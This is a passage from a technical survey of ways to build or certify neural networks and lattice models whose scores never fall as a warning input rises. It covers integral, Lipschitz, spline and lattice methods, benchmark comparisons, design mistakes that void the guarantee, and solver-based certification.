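c(w, x) = b(x) + ∫₀ʷ g(t, x) dt,

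where b and g are networks and g is always positive. The slope of the score in w is g(w, x), so the score always rises. The weights inside g can have any sign, and making the output positive requires only a suitable final activation. This method also guarantees that the policy reacts to the warning, because the score strictly increases.

The computer has to approximate the integral, which takes several evaluations of g for each score and can break the guarantee. For example, suppose g is 1 up to t = 1 and then drops to 0.01. A crude rule that multiplies w by the value of g at the midpoint between 0 and w gives 1.9 at w = 1.9 but only 0.021 at w = 2.1, although the true integral rises slightly. A safer method evaluates g at values of t that do not depend on w, treats g as constant between them, and adds up the areas, so a higher warning can only add area.

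With several warnings, the designer can sum one integral per warning, but the warnings then cannot reinforce one another. Feeding the integrals into a monotone network instead allows them to.

### Adding back the steepest fall

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams introduced another method in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). If the slope of a network g in w is never below −L, adding L·w makes the slope non-negative everywhere. For example, the score of the network in the first section rises with slope 1 and then falls with slope −1. With L = 1, adding w changes these slopes to 2 and 0, so the score no longer falls.

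For several warnings, the method limits how much g can change in relation to the total change in its inputs. If the warnings rise from w to w′ and x stays fixed, then

g(w′, x) − g(w, x) ≥ −L Σᵢ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ).

Adding L Σᵢ wᵢ to g cancels the largest possible fall in g as any wᵢ increases, so c(w, x) = g(w, x) + L Σᵢ wᵢ is monotone in each wᵢ. The added term does not depend on x, so the score can still rise or fall as x changes.

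Measuring the change as a sum lets the slope of g in each warning range from −L to L independently of the others, so the slopes of the final score range from 0 to 2L. If the designer instead limited g relative to the ordinary straight-line distance, the final score could not ignore two warnings at once. To do so, it would need g to have slope −L in both, and the steepest slope of g would then be √2·L, which exceeds the limit.

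The method also needs a way to bound the slope of g. Each unit or input has a total outgoing weight, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights on its outgoing connections. If no activation has a slope steeper than 1, the product of the largest such total in each layer is a valid L. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* scales the weights during training to keep this product below a chosen limit.

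The bound may be far above the true value. In the two-unit example, the largest totals are 2 in the first layer and 2 in the second, so the bound is L = 4 although the true value is 1. Adding 4w would give slopes of 5 and 3, so the score would rise steeply everywhere. To produce a flat response, a network must reach the limit exactly, which is hard with ReLU because it is flat for half its inputs. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* notes that ReLU networks with a weight limit of 1 cannot even fit the absolute value |x|. The method therefore uses GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within small groups of units and so passes on every change at full strength.

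A proof shows that networks with GroupSort can approximate every function within the slope limit, but it assumes a different way of scaling the weights. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* acknowledges this gap and reports finding no function that a deep enough network could not fit well. The final score cannot rise more steeply than 2L, so a designer who wants a sharp threshold needs a large L.

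### Learned curves on each connection

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) starts from a type of network that has a learned curve on each connection instead of a single weight. Each unit adds up the values of its incoming curves. People can plot every curve, which makes the network easier to inspect.

Each curve is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, and it rises throughout if its coefficients are in increasing order. To ensure this, the network stores the first coefficient directly and computes each later one by adding an exponential, which is always positive, to the previous one. It also restricts the curves' scaling weights to positive values. Like the layer of Sartor and colleagues, this design is monotone for all values of the trained parameters, so it needs only ordinary training. An earlier monotone version needed a correction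 during training to keep its parameters within the permitted set.

Krasnov and colleagues mention partial monotonicity as a next step and would obtain it by masking individual connections. Until then, a designer can place their network after an unconstrained network that processes x, as in the chest X-ray example.

Krasnov and colleagues also estimate how many extra features the constraint requires when a network serves only to produce features for telling classes apart. Any smooth feature is the sum of an increasing part and a decreasing part, so storing the increasing part and the negative of the decreasing part gives two increasing features. Using this idea, they prove that if the original features separate the classes into ball-shaped clusters, some monotone network can produce the same clusters with at most twice as many features. The result does not show that training will find such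 a network.

### What universal approximation promises

For several of these methods, a universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network of the given type can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded domain to within any chosen positive error. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this network, that the network will be small, or that it will be accurate outside the domain, although it will still be monotone there. An accurate approximation can also be flat over short stretches where the true function rises, so the policy may not react to every small increase in a warning.

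Mikulincer and Reichman studied how large such networks must be, using threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a certain level and 0 otherwise. Two layers, counting the output, can approximate every continuous function if the weights are unrestricted, but with non-negative weights they cannot approximate every continuous monotone function, even with only two inputs. Adding one point to their example gives a simple proof. Suppose the score should be 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Some unit that raises the score must be off at (0, 0) and on at (1, 1). If its weights are a₁ and a₂, then a₁ + a₂ reaches its threshold, and so does the larger of 2a₁ and 2a₂. The unit is therefore also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2), where it raises the score above 0, and no other unit can lower it.

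Four layers are always enough. Before this result, the best construction for d inputs needed d + 1 layers. Whether three suffice was still open when Mikulincer and Reichman wrote. For a function whose slope never exceeds L, their network needs at most

(d + 2)(L√d / ε)^d

units to stay within an error of ε. With four inputs, a slope limit of 1 and an error of 0.1, that is 960,000 units. This is an upper bound, and a particular function may need far fewer.

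Some monotone functions, however, require far larger networks when the weights must be non-negative. Mikulincer and Reichman constructed a monotone function of d inputs that an unrestricted network can approximate to any fixed accuracy with a number of units polynomial in d. A network with non-negative weights needs at least e^(d^α) units, for some positive α, to get within an error of ½. The proof builds on a classical result that some monotone functions need far larger logic circuits without NOT gates, which play a role similar to that of negative weights in a neural network.

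That function was built to be hard, so the result does not show that practical policies need enormous monotone networks. The result also applies only when every unit is monotone, so it does not cover the Lipschitz and integral methods, whose networks can contain negative weights. A designer who finds non-negative weights too restrictive can also train an unrestricted network and then try to certify that it is monotone.

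### Accuracy and cost

Researchers usually compare these methods on five public datasets, where the tasks are predicting reoffending (COMPAS), loan defaults, heart disease, the number of comments on blog posts, and cars' fuel economy. In the table below, the last two rows come from Krasnov and colleagues and the others from Sartor and colleagues. The first three results columns show the percentage of correct predictions, and the last two show errors, where lower is better.

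| Method | COMPAS | Loans | Heart | Blogs | Fuel economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 68.5 | 63.7 | – | 0.176 | – |
| Unrestricted training, then certification | 68.8 | 65.2 | – | 0.159 | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid units | 69.3 | 65.2 | 89 | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 | 64.9 | 75 | 0.163 | 10.14 |
| Mixed activations | 69.2 | 65.3 | 89 | 0.154 | 8.37 |
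| Lipschitz method | 69.3 | 65.4 | 90 | 0.160 | 7.58 |
| Activation chosen by weight sign | 69.5 | 65.4 | 94 | 0.149 | 7.34 |
| Smooth min-max network | 69.5 | 65.4 | 88.5 | 0.192 | 7.51 |
| Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network | 69.6 | 65.5 | 89.6 | 0.154 | 6.7 |

Sartor and colleagues' layer is best or tied for best on all five datasets in their comparison. Krasnov and colleagues did not include it in theirs, so the table doesn't show which of the two newest methods is better. The lower error that Krasnov and colleagues report for fuel economy has a standard deviation of 4.2, and that dataset contains only 398 cars. A reduced version of the smooth min-max network had an error of 0.154 on blogs, down from 0.192 for the original version.

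Most of the differences are too small to guide a choice. Runje and Shankaranarayana reproduce an older test in which networks with non-negative weights scored 67.3 per cent on COMPAS, whereas Sartor and colleagues obtained 69.3 per cent with the basic recipe and sigmoid units. This two-point gap is larger than any difference on COMPAS between the methods published since 2022. The reported spread can also mislead, because Runje and Shankaranarayana averaged only the best five of ten runs.

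The networks have shrunk much more than their accuracy has changed. On COMPAS, the certified network of 2020 had 23,112 parameters, and the network with mixed activations had 2,317. The Lipschitz network of 2023 had 37 and predicted slightly better than the certified one. Networks this small take little compute to run, and none of the methods that build in monotonicity needs a solver after training.

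The constraint can also improve accuracy when the true relationship is monotone. Krasnov and colleagues fitted random polynomials that increase with each input. With six inputs, the median squared error was 0.05 for their monotone network and 0.02 for the smooth min-max network. Without the constraint, the same type of network as theirs had an error of 16,063 because it fitted the training data but failed badly on new points.

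Tan argues that monotone networks should be compared with other models that guarantee monotonicity, because a comparison with unconstrained models measures the performance lost to a guarantee that other models already provide. Boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, can enforce monotonicity while they are built, and lenders already use them. On these datasets the neural networks still do better than the trees, though on COMPAS by only about one percentage point.

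### How to choose

For a policy with a few warnings and many other inputs x, an unconstrained network for x followed by the layers of Sartor and colleagues is a reasonable default. These layers work without sign restrictions on the trained weights or a special activation, and they did well on all five datasets. The plain recipe with sigmoid units is a useful baseline, but its score levels off for warnings far above those in the training data.

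The Lipschitz method suits a designer who also wants to limit how much a small measurement error can change the score. It requires a sensible value of L, and the designer should first put all the inputs on comparable scales. Integration suits a policy that must always react to a single important warning. If people need to inspect each input's effect, monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and look-up-table models are both options.

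### Mistakes that void the guarantee

Each of these proofs covers a particular sequence of operations, and adding one more can invalidate it without any visible effect on accuracy. Normalisation layers are a common example. Batch normalisation, which helps training by standardising the values of each unit, computes

γ(z − μ)/s + β,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation. Sartor and colleagues point out that this is monotone only if γ is not negative, so the designer has to enforce that too. The mean and standard deviation must also stay fixed after training. If the system recomputes them for each batch of patients, one patient's warning can change another's score.

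Layer normalisation is worse, because it standardises the units of a single input against one another. If two units have the values 0 and 1, it turns them into −1 and 1. If a stronger warning raises the first unit to 2 and leaves the second at 1, they become 1 and −1, so the second unit's output falls although its input has not changed. Standard transformers, the networks behind language models, use this kind of normalisation, so monotone transformer layers need a different design.

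The proof also fails for some popular activations. The original Kolmogorov-Arnold network uses SiLU, which multiplies z by a sigmoid of z. As z rises from −3 to −1, SiLU falls from −0.14 to −0.27. Krasnov and colleagues replaced it with ReLU for this reason.

A skip connection, which carries an input directly to a later layer, can break monotonicity just as any other path can. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) sends the inputs to every layer and requires non-negative weights on all these connections. In the Lipschitz method, the skip connection that adds L·w provides the entire guarantee, so a wrong sign there is especially harmful. If low blood oxygen is the warning and the network receives the raw measurement, the designer must subtract L times that measurement rather than add it.

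Preprocessing can break the guarantee. Suppose a program rescales each record so that its inputs add up to 1. A record with w = 1 and x = 1 becomes (0.5, 0.5), and raising w to 3 changes it to (0.75, 0.25). Raising the warning has changed x, and the network can respond to x in any direction. Subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed positive number is safe because it treats each input separately. Tan's rule is that the complete system is monotone if every step from the raw warnings to the score is monotone.

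Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, can also break the guarantee. It is usually used only during training, but some systems keep it on afterwards to estimate uncertainty. Switching off the same units for both inputs preserves the order, and Tan proves such a guarantee for each random sample of the network. But if the system picks new units to switch off for the stronger warning, the score can fall by chance.

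The designer should therefore test the deployed system from its raw inputs to its final action, raising one or more warnings at random and checking that the action never becomes less cautious. Passing the test proves nothing about untested inputs, but the architecture is supposed to allow no exceptions, so a single failure shows that the system contains an error.

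## Lattice models

A lattice model is a learned look-up table that stores a score for each point of a grid over the inputs and interpolates between these points to score other inputs. Each stored number is the score of one particular input, unlike the weights in the previous section's networks, which mean little on their own. An auditor can therefore check the effect of a warning by comparing pairs of stored numbers.

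### Interpolating between corners

Suppose a policy has one warning w and one other input x, and both run from 0 to 1. The smallest grid has four points, at the corners of a square. Let θ₁₀ be the score at w = 1 and x = 0, and label the other corners in the same way, with w first. Multilinear interpolation then gives

c(w, x) = (1 − w)(1 − x)θ₀₀ + (1 − w)x θ₀₁ + w(1 − x)θ₁₀ + wx θ₁₁.

The four multipliers are never negative and add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the corner values, with more weight on nearer corners. At a corner, the score equals the value stored there. On a finer grid, the same formula applies within the cell that contains the input.

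The slope of the score in w is

(1 − x)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

If θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁, the slope in w is an average of two nonnegative numbers, so the score never falls as w rises. If θ₁₀ < θ₀₀, the slope is negative at x = 0, and if θ₁₁ < θ₀₁, it is negative at x = 1. The model is therefore monotone in w exactly when both inequalities hold. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, prove the same result for any number of inputs, with one inequality for each pair of corners that differ only in the warning.

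Because the condition is exact, it excludes no monotone table. For example, the corner values 0, 1, 1 and 1 give the score w + x − wx, which is monotone in both inputs even though one coefficient is negative. A rule against negative coefficients would exclude this table.

With θ₀₀ = 0.1, θ₀₁ = 0.4, θ₁₀ = 0.6 and θ₁₁ = 0.3, the slope in w is 0.5(1 − x) − 0.1x = 0.5 − 0.6x, which is negative when x exceeds 5/6. At x = 1, a full warning lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.3. Only θ₀₁ and θ₁₁ are in the wrong order, and the repair with the smallest squared change sets both to their average, 0.35. The slope is then 0.5(1 − x), so the score never falls as w increases, but at x = 1 the warning has no effect on it.

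This repair may be stricter than a particular policy needs. If the policy acts cautiously whenever the score reaches 0.5, the original table already gives monotone decisions, because the score falls as w rises only where it starts at 0.4 or less. Gupta and colleagues report training lattices whose decisions were monotone although their scores were not. With a threshold of 0.35, however, a full warning at x = 1 would make the policy less cautious, so a designer who may later move the threshold should still repair the score.

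### Calibrators

With only two grid points per input, the score changes linearly with each input, which rarely suits raw measurements. Lattice models therefore first pass each input through a calibrator, a curve made of straight pieces. The designer fixes a set of input values, called keypoints, and training sets the output at each one. A calibrator is itself a lattice with one input, so it is monotone exactly when its outputs never decrease from one keypoint to the next. A monotone calibrator followed by a monotone lattice is monotone.

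Calibrators can greatly reduce the number of grid points a lattice needs. Gupta and colleagues trained a lattice on five inputs to predict whether an advertisement matches a web search. With calibrators, the model needed 57 parameters and was right 78.7 per cent of the time. Without them, it needed a finer grid with 1,024 parameters and was right 78.4 per cent of the time.

A calibrator can also turn categories into numbers, and the designer can choose to order only some of the categories. An example in *Flexible, controlled and interpretable ML with lattice based models*, TensorFlow's introduction to its open-source library TensorFlow Lattice, has four categories and requires only that the second category's number be at least as high as the first's.

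When a reading is missing, the model can either learn a substitute value or give "missing" its own grid points. In a task that matched business listings, separate grid points gave 81.9 per cent accuracy and substitute values gave 80.7 per cent. Gupta and colleagues suggest keeping the score for a missing reading between the scores for the lowest and highest readings. If an attacker might suppress the warning, the designer should instead require each "missing" grid point to score at least as high as the strongest-warning grid point with the same other inputs.

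### Training within the constraints

Each pair of partners gives one linear inequality, such as θ₀₁ ≤ θ₁₁. Training changes the values in small steps to reduce the error, and a step can break some of the inequalities. The algorithm then projects the table, which means replacing it with the nearest table that satisfies them all. Projection is easy for calibrators because the algorithm only has to average neighbouring outputs that are in the wrong order. For example, it turns 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 into 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9.

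Projection is harder when several inputs are monotone, because each corner then belongs to several pairs. Suppose the score in the example must rise with x as well as w. Then θ₁₀ (0.6) must also not exceed θ₁₁ (0.3). Averaging θ₀₁ and θ₁₁ first, then θ₁₀ and θ₁₁, gives θ₀₁ = 0.35 and θ₁₀ = θ₁₁ = 0.475. This table is monotone, but the nearest monotone table leaves θ₀₁ at 0.4 and sets the other two to 0.45. Dykstra's algorithm, which TensorFlow lists among the library's functions, finds the nearest table by cycling through the constraints and undoing the previous correction for each constraint before making a new one.

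Exact projection after every step is slow for large tables. Gupta and colleagues instead follow each training step until it meets an inequality, then continue along that boundary, so the table stays monotone throughout. Methods that approach the projection gradually may leave tiny violations, which a final function in the library removes. An auditor does not have to trust any of these methods, because the stored values are enough to check every pair without a solver or the training data.

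### Too many corners

A lattice with D inputs and two grid points per input has 2^D corners, so ten inputs need 1,024 values and twenty need 1,048,576. Making all twenty monotone also requires more than ten million inequalities. Gupta and colleagues put the practical limit at not much more than twenty inputs.

Evaluating the score can be much cheaper than storing the table. Simplex interpolation sorts the inputs by size and uses only D + 1 corners. With two inputs and w ≥ x, it gives

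c(w, x) = (1 − w)θ₀₀ + (w − x)θ₁₀ + xθ₁₁,

and the same comparisons between partners guarantee monotonicity. At twenty inputs, Gupta and colleagues measured 750 nanoseconds per score, compared with about 12 milliseconds for multilinear interpolation. With corner values 0, 1, 1 and 1, the formula gives exactly the larger of w and x, which ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot even approximate closely.

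Canini, Cotter and colleagues reduce storage in *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* by adding up many small lattices that each use a few of the inputs. Fifty lattices with five inputs each have only 1,600 corners in total. The sum is monotone if every small lattice is monotone and no lattice has a negative weight.

The designer must then decide which inputs share a lattice. If two warnings never share one, the model can only add their effects, so it cannot save most of its response for cases where both are high. Crystals, a method by Canini and colleagues, trains a small lattice on every pair of inputs and squares the difference between the slopes on its opposite edges. In the unrepaired example, the slopes in w are 0.5 and −0.1, which gives 0.36. A pair whose effects only add gives zero. Crystals then groups the inputs so that pairs with large values share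 a lattice.

*Monotonic Kronecker-Factored Lattice* (Morioka, Louidor and Bakst, 2021) keeps all the inputs in one lattice but makes the score a product of curves, one per input. Twenty inputs with two grid points each then need 40 numbers instead of about a million. If the score is f(w)g(x), where w is the warning, its slope in w is the slope of f times g(x), so the warning's effect would reverse if g changed sign. With two or more monotone inputs, monotonicity is guaranteed if no curve is ever negative and the curves for those inputs never fall.

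A single product is rigid, so the model adds several. The repaired example needs two:

| | At w = 0 | At w = 1 | At x = 0 | At x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Second product | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |

Each product is monotone in w, so their sum is too. A sum of enough products can reproduce any lattice, although Morioka and colleagues warn that complex problems may need impractically many.

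A third approach lays the grid over the warnings only. *Hierarchical Lattice Layer for Partially Monotone Neural Networks*, by Yanagisawa, Miyaguchi and Katsuki, uses an ordinary neural network to compute the corner values from x. With one warning and three grid points, the network outputs three fractions between 0 and 1. The first is the score at the lowest point, and each later fraction is the share of the remaining distance to 1 that the score moves. The fractions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25 give scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. With several warnings, each corner starts from the highest score among its neighbours with less warning. The score therefore never falls as a warning rises, whatever the network outputs, so training needs no projection. The number of warnings has to be small, but x can be large.

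### Deep lattice networks

*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that stacks calibrators, groups of small lattices, and linear layers that mix the inputs. To preserve the guarantee, every later layer treats the output of any lattice with at least one monotone input as monotone. The linear layers use non-negative weights for monotone inputs and separate, unrestricted weights for the rest.

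The layers between the lattices are necessary. You et al. prove that if lattices with multilinear interpolation feed directly into one another, and each uses different inputs, the result is only another lattice over all the inputs. Lattices with simplex interpolation can compute minima and maxima, so two layers of them and a linear layer can approximate any partially monotone function on a bounded domain, just as the min-max networks of the previous section can.

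### What the experiments found

Gupta and colleagues tested single lattices on problems from Google, with monotonicity requirements that the engineers had confirmed. They compared the lattices with a linear model and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and does not guarantee monotonicity. The last three columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Training examples | Inputs (monotone) | Linear model | Random forest | Monotone lattice |
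|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching business listings | 8,000 | 9 (7) | 66.6 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| Matching advertisements to searches | 235,996 | 5 (5) | 77.2 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| Deciding whether to display a page element | 20,000 | 16 (15) | 54.6 | 61.3 | 63.0 |

Removing the constraints lowered accuracy on the business listings to 81.4 per cent. The constraints probably helped by preventing the model from fitting noise in a small dataset.

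In a fourth test, on 400 million pairs of YouTube videos, the constrained model was about half a percentage point worse at predicting which of two videos a user would click. But when both kinds of model ranked videos for real users, the constrained ones did better on measures of engagement. The recorded clicks covered only videos that the old system had ranked highly, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that the unconstrained model gained accuracy on those by distorting its scores for the rest. Wang and Gupta warn about this kind of bias, which training and test data share.

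Three of the papers also report results on Adult, a public dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The monotone models have four constraints, including ones for education and weekly working hours.

| Model | Correct (%) | Parameters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 85.21 | – | Canini and colleagues |
| Single lattice, unconstrained | 84.96 | – | Canini and colleagues |
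| Single lattice | 85.36 | – | Canini and colleagues |
| Crystals ensemble | 85.53 | – | Canini and colleagues |
| Crystals ensemble | 85.87 | 3,360 | You and colleagues |
| Min-max network | 84.63 | 57,330 | You and colleagues |
| Deep lattice network | 86.08 | 40,549 | You and colleagues |
| Single lattice | 85.51 | 16,552 | Morioka and colleagues |
| Factored lattice | 86.24 | 395 | Morioka and colleagues |

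The table does not establish whether the deep or the factored lattice is more accurate, because their results differ by less than the two results for Crystals do. The factored lattice is much smaller, with about a hundredth as many parameters as the deep one.

Deep lattice networks again beat Crystals only slightly on the other three datasets in You et al., all from a large internet company. For example, when the models were trained on American data and tested on data from twenty other countries, the deep lattice network with the best validation score was 72.48 per cent accurate and Crystals was 72.01 per cent accurate. ReLU networks with non-negative weights did worst on both datasets where You et al. tried them, as one would expect if the true relationships are not convex.

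Later papers criticise lattices more for their rigidity and the resources they need than for their accuracy. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) accepts that deep lattice networks outperformed earlier methods but objects that interpolation makes the response "step-wise and non-intuitive". The response is continuous, though its slope can change abruptly at a keypoint or grid point. Yanagisawa and colleagues aimed only to match the ordinary lattice layer's accuracy, and report that their design did.

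### Other constraints for safety rules

Many other rules also become inequalities between corner values. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, show how to enforce several kinds in multi-layer lattice models. One kind concerns trust and applies when input a is a measurement and input b indicates how reliable it is. The model must respond more strongly to a when b is high. With a as the first index, this requires

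θ₁₁ − θ₀₁ ≥ θ₁₀ − θ₀₀.

This would help with the smoke sensor that outputs its maximum reading when its wiring fails. Let a be the smoke reading, and let b be 1 if the wiring passes a test and 0 if it fails. With θ₀₀ = 0.4, θ₁₀ = 0.6, θ₀₁ = 0.1 and θ₁₁ = 0.9, a maximum reading raises the score by 0.8 if the wiring passes and by 0.2 if it fails. More smoke never lowers the score in either case.

With these values, a silent sensor with sound wiring gets the lowest score, 0.1, so an attacker gains the most by silencing the sensor without failing the wiring test. A designer concerned about this attack can raise θ₀₁ to 0.4, which gives a silent sensor the same score whether or not it seems reliable. The trust inequality still holds, because 0.5 is more than 0.2.

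Dominance constraints require one input to matter at least as much as another. For example, a confirmed malware signature should count at least as much as a vague suspicion. Unimodality constraints let the score change direction once, which suits body temperature. With grid points at 34, 37 and 40 degrees, the designer can require the score to be lowest at 37 and to rise on both sides, without splitting temperature into two warnings.

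Inequality constraints can also control how retraining changes a model. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues suggest keeping each corner of a new table within a fixed margin of the old model's score. If the constraint instead only prevents corner values from decreasing, and the calibrators stay the same, the new policy is at least as cautious as the old one everywhere, because both scores average their corner values with the same multipliers.

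Other neural networks have fewer such options. *Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) notes that much work remains on architectures for joint constraints and for supermodularity. The trust inequality is the two-input case of supermodularity.

### Where lattices fit

Lattices suit policies with a few numeric inputs that people understand, especially if a regulator or customer wants to inspect the model. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) uses lattices instead of ordinary networks partly because they guarantee monotonicity and because people can interpret their parameters directly, without plotting the model's response. The designer can also state the guarantee before training. In the law-school example, Unofficial Google Data Science's *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (2020) points out that the designer can promise users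 in advance that the model will never penalise higher grades or test scores. Companies have also used lattices at scale, and Tan notes their use in production ranking systems.

Lattices do not suit raw images or text. Even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels would need a lattice with 2^784 corners. Small lattices or products would not solve the deeper problem that a brighter pixel is not a reason for more caution. Words are not numbers, and their meaning depends on the words around them.

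A lattice can, however, make the final decision from the outputs of larger models. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues used one to combine two systems that each estimated the probabilities of seven categories of user. Accuracy was 6.5 per cent higher with the second system than with the first alone, 7.4 per cent higher with the average of the two, and 9.7 per cent higher with the lattice. They did not impose monotonicity in this test, but a designer could do so.

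In such an arrangement, the guarantee covers only the lattice: if one upstream score rises and the others stay the same, the final score cannot fall. But the larger model may lower some of its scores when the input becomes more dangerous. Suppose it rates an email from 0 to 1 for suspicious links and for pressure on the reader, and the lattice averages the two. An attacker adds a second malicious link and softens the wording. The link score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the pressure score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so the final score drops from 0.7 to 0.5 even though the lattice is monotone and the email is more dangerous.

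The guarantee is more useful for a warning that goes directly to the lattice, such as a virus scanner's alarm. For a given email, a stronger alarm then never lowers the final score, even if the larger model's scores for the text are wrong. This holds only if the larger model does not also receive the alarm, because a stronger alarm could then lower that model's scores.

Yanagisawa and colleagues' design allows the larger model more influence. The email can go to the network that supplies the corner values, while the alarm goes only to the grid. The email can therefore change the strength of the policy's response to the alarm or cancel the response, but cannot reverse it.

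## Certifying a trained network or finding a counterexample

A designer can also train a network with no restrictions on its weights, then search for a counterexample, meaning a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. If the search finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on both inputs. If the search proves that the stated domain contains no such pair, the proof is a certificate. The search can also run out of time before doing either.

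A network with two units is enough to show both outcomes. Let w and x run from 0 to 1, and let the score be

c(w, x) = 2 ReLU(w) − 3 ReLU(w + x − 1).

At x = 0 the second unit outputs zero, so the score rises from 0 to 2 as the warning w grows. At x = 1 the score is 2w − 3w = −w, which falls from 0 to −1. At x = 0.5 the score rises from 0 with no warning to 1 at half strength, then falls to 0.5 at full strength. An auditor who compared only the weakest and strongest warnings could miss that fall.

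Changing the 3 to 1.5 removes the problem. The slope in w is then 2 while the second unit is off and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 while it is on, so the score never falls as w increases. This argument certifies the network, but a network with 100 units could have up to 2^100 combinations of units that are on or off, which is too many to check by hand.

### Translating the network for a solver

Liu and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The sums inside a network are already linear, so only the ReLU has to be rewritten in this form.

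Let s be the sum that enters a unit and y the unit's output. Let l and u be limits that s cannot pass anywhere in the domain, with l at or below zero and u at or above it. A variable z is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The solver then needs four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ uz, y ≤ s − l(1 − z).

If z = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal s. If z = 0, the first and third force y to be zero. The inequalities also ensure that s is nonnegative in the first case and nonpositive in the second.

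To check a single case, the solver keeps x fixed and looks for the highest score at any warning no stronger than the current one. If that score exceeds the current score, the policy becomes less cautious as the warning rises to its current level. When there are several warnings, the solver varies them all together.

To check the whole domain, Liu and colleagues minimise the slope. Suppose the network has one hidden layer, unit i gives the warning the weight vᵢ, and the output gives the unit the weight aᵢ. Each unit that is on contributes aᵢvᵢ to the slope, so the solver minimises

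a₁v₁z₁ + … + aₙvₙzₙ

over all inputs in the box. Two inequalities per unit, s ≤ uz and s ≥ l(1 − z), tie each z to the sign of its sum. If the minimum is zero or more, the network is monotone in w. A designer with several warnings repeats the calculation for each one.

In the example, the slope is 2z₁ − 3z₂, which reaches its minimum of −1 wherever w + x exceeds 1. Replacing the 3 with 1.5 raises the minimum to 0.5.

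A solver given only these inequalities would return different answers, because they allow either value of z when a sum is exactly zero. Both sums are zero at w = 0 and x = 1, so the solver can set z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 and return −3 for the original network and −1.5 for the repaired one, although neither score has such a slope anywhere. This flaw can cause a false alarm but never a false certificate, because the solver still considers the true slopes. Here w is never negative, so the designer can fix z₁ at 1 and get the correct minima. In general, the designer should confirm an alarm by running the network on two nearby inputs.

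### Why a lower bound is enough

Finding the exact minimum can take a very long time, and Liu and colleagues considered it impractical with around 1,000 on-off variables. But a certificate only requires proof that the minimum is not negative, which solvers can often provide well before they find the minimum itself.

Suppose a network has slope 1 − 0.8z₁ − 0.8z₂ and no input turns on both units, so the true minimum is 0.2. The solver first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy, but it may allow z₁ = z₂ = 0.7, which gives a slope of −0.12. The solver then splits the problem by which units are on. It finds that they cannot both be on, and the other cases have slopes of 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the network is monotone.

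For a larger network, the solver keeps splitting cases, and its lower bound on the slope rises. It can stop with a certificate once the bound reaches zero, or with a counterexample once it finds a region where the slope is negative. If time runs out when the bound is −0.3 and the lowest slope found is 0.2, the network may or may not be monotone.

### Deeper networks and false alarms

In a deeper network, the warning reaches the output along many paths, and a path contributes to the slope only if every unit on it is on. Liu and colleagues' formula therefore needs a separate on-off variable for every path. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units each has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths.

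They therefore divide the network into blocks of two layers and certify each block separately. This is sufficient because a chain of monotone blocks is monotone, but it can reject networks that are monotone as a whole. For example, if one block computes h = 1 − w and the next computes 1 − h, the result is w, yet both blocks fail the check. The limits on each block's inputs can also cause false rejections, because they may allow combinations that the previous block never produces.

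To reduce false alarms, Liu and colleagues train every block to be monotone. They use two-layer blocks because checking a single layer would only mean checking the signs of its weights. Two-layer blocks restrict the weights much less. In one of their networks, the product of the weights was negative along 42,972 of 100,000 paths.

Another encoding avoids counting paths. The solver receives two copies of the network with the same x and searches for a warning that is stronger in the second copy than in the first but gives a lower score. The number of on-off conditions then grows with the number of units. Sivaraman and colleagues use this encoding with a solver for logical formulas about real numbers, but the search is still slow. Finding the worst pair for a single input of their fuel-economy model took 48.29 minutes.

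### What the search finds that plots miss

The COMPAS network from the first section shows why a search for counterexamples is useful. All four plots looked right, but the network had a counterexample. Its four monotone inputs were counts of adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other convictions. Liu and colleagues had trained it with a penalty for falling scores, so a designer who relied on the penalty and the plots would have approved it.

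Liu and colleagues also trained networks until they passed the check. On COMPAS, these networks classified 68.8 per cent of the test data correctly, compared with 67.9 per cent for a deep lattice network. Certifying a two-layer network with 100 hidden units took less than 4 seconds on a computer with 48 processor cores.

The designer may not need a much larger network. On validation data, a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units was right 68.02 per cent of the time, while the largest network tested, with about eighteen times as many parameters, was right 68.42 per cent.

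### Retraining a network that fails

At each training step, Liu and colleagues draw 1,024 random points from the domain, square every negative slope at those points, and add the average to the training objective as a weighted penalty. If the trained network fails the check, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again.

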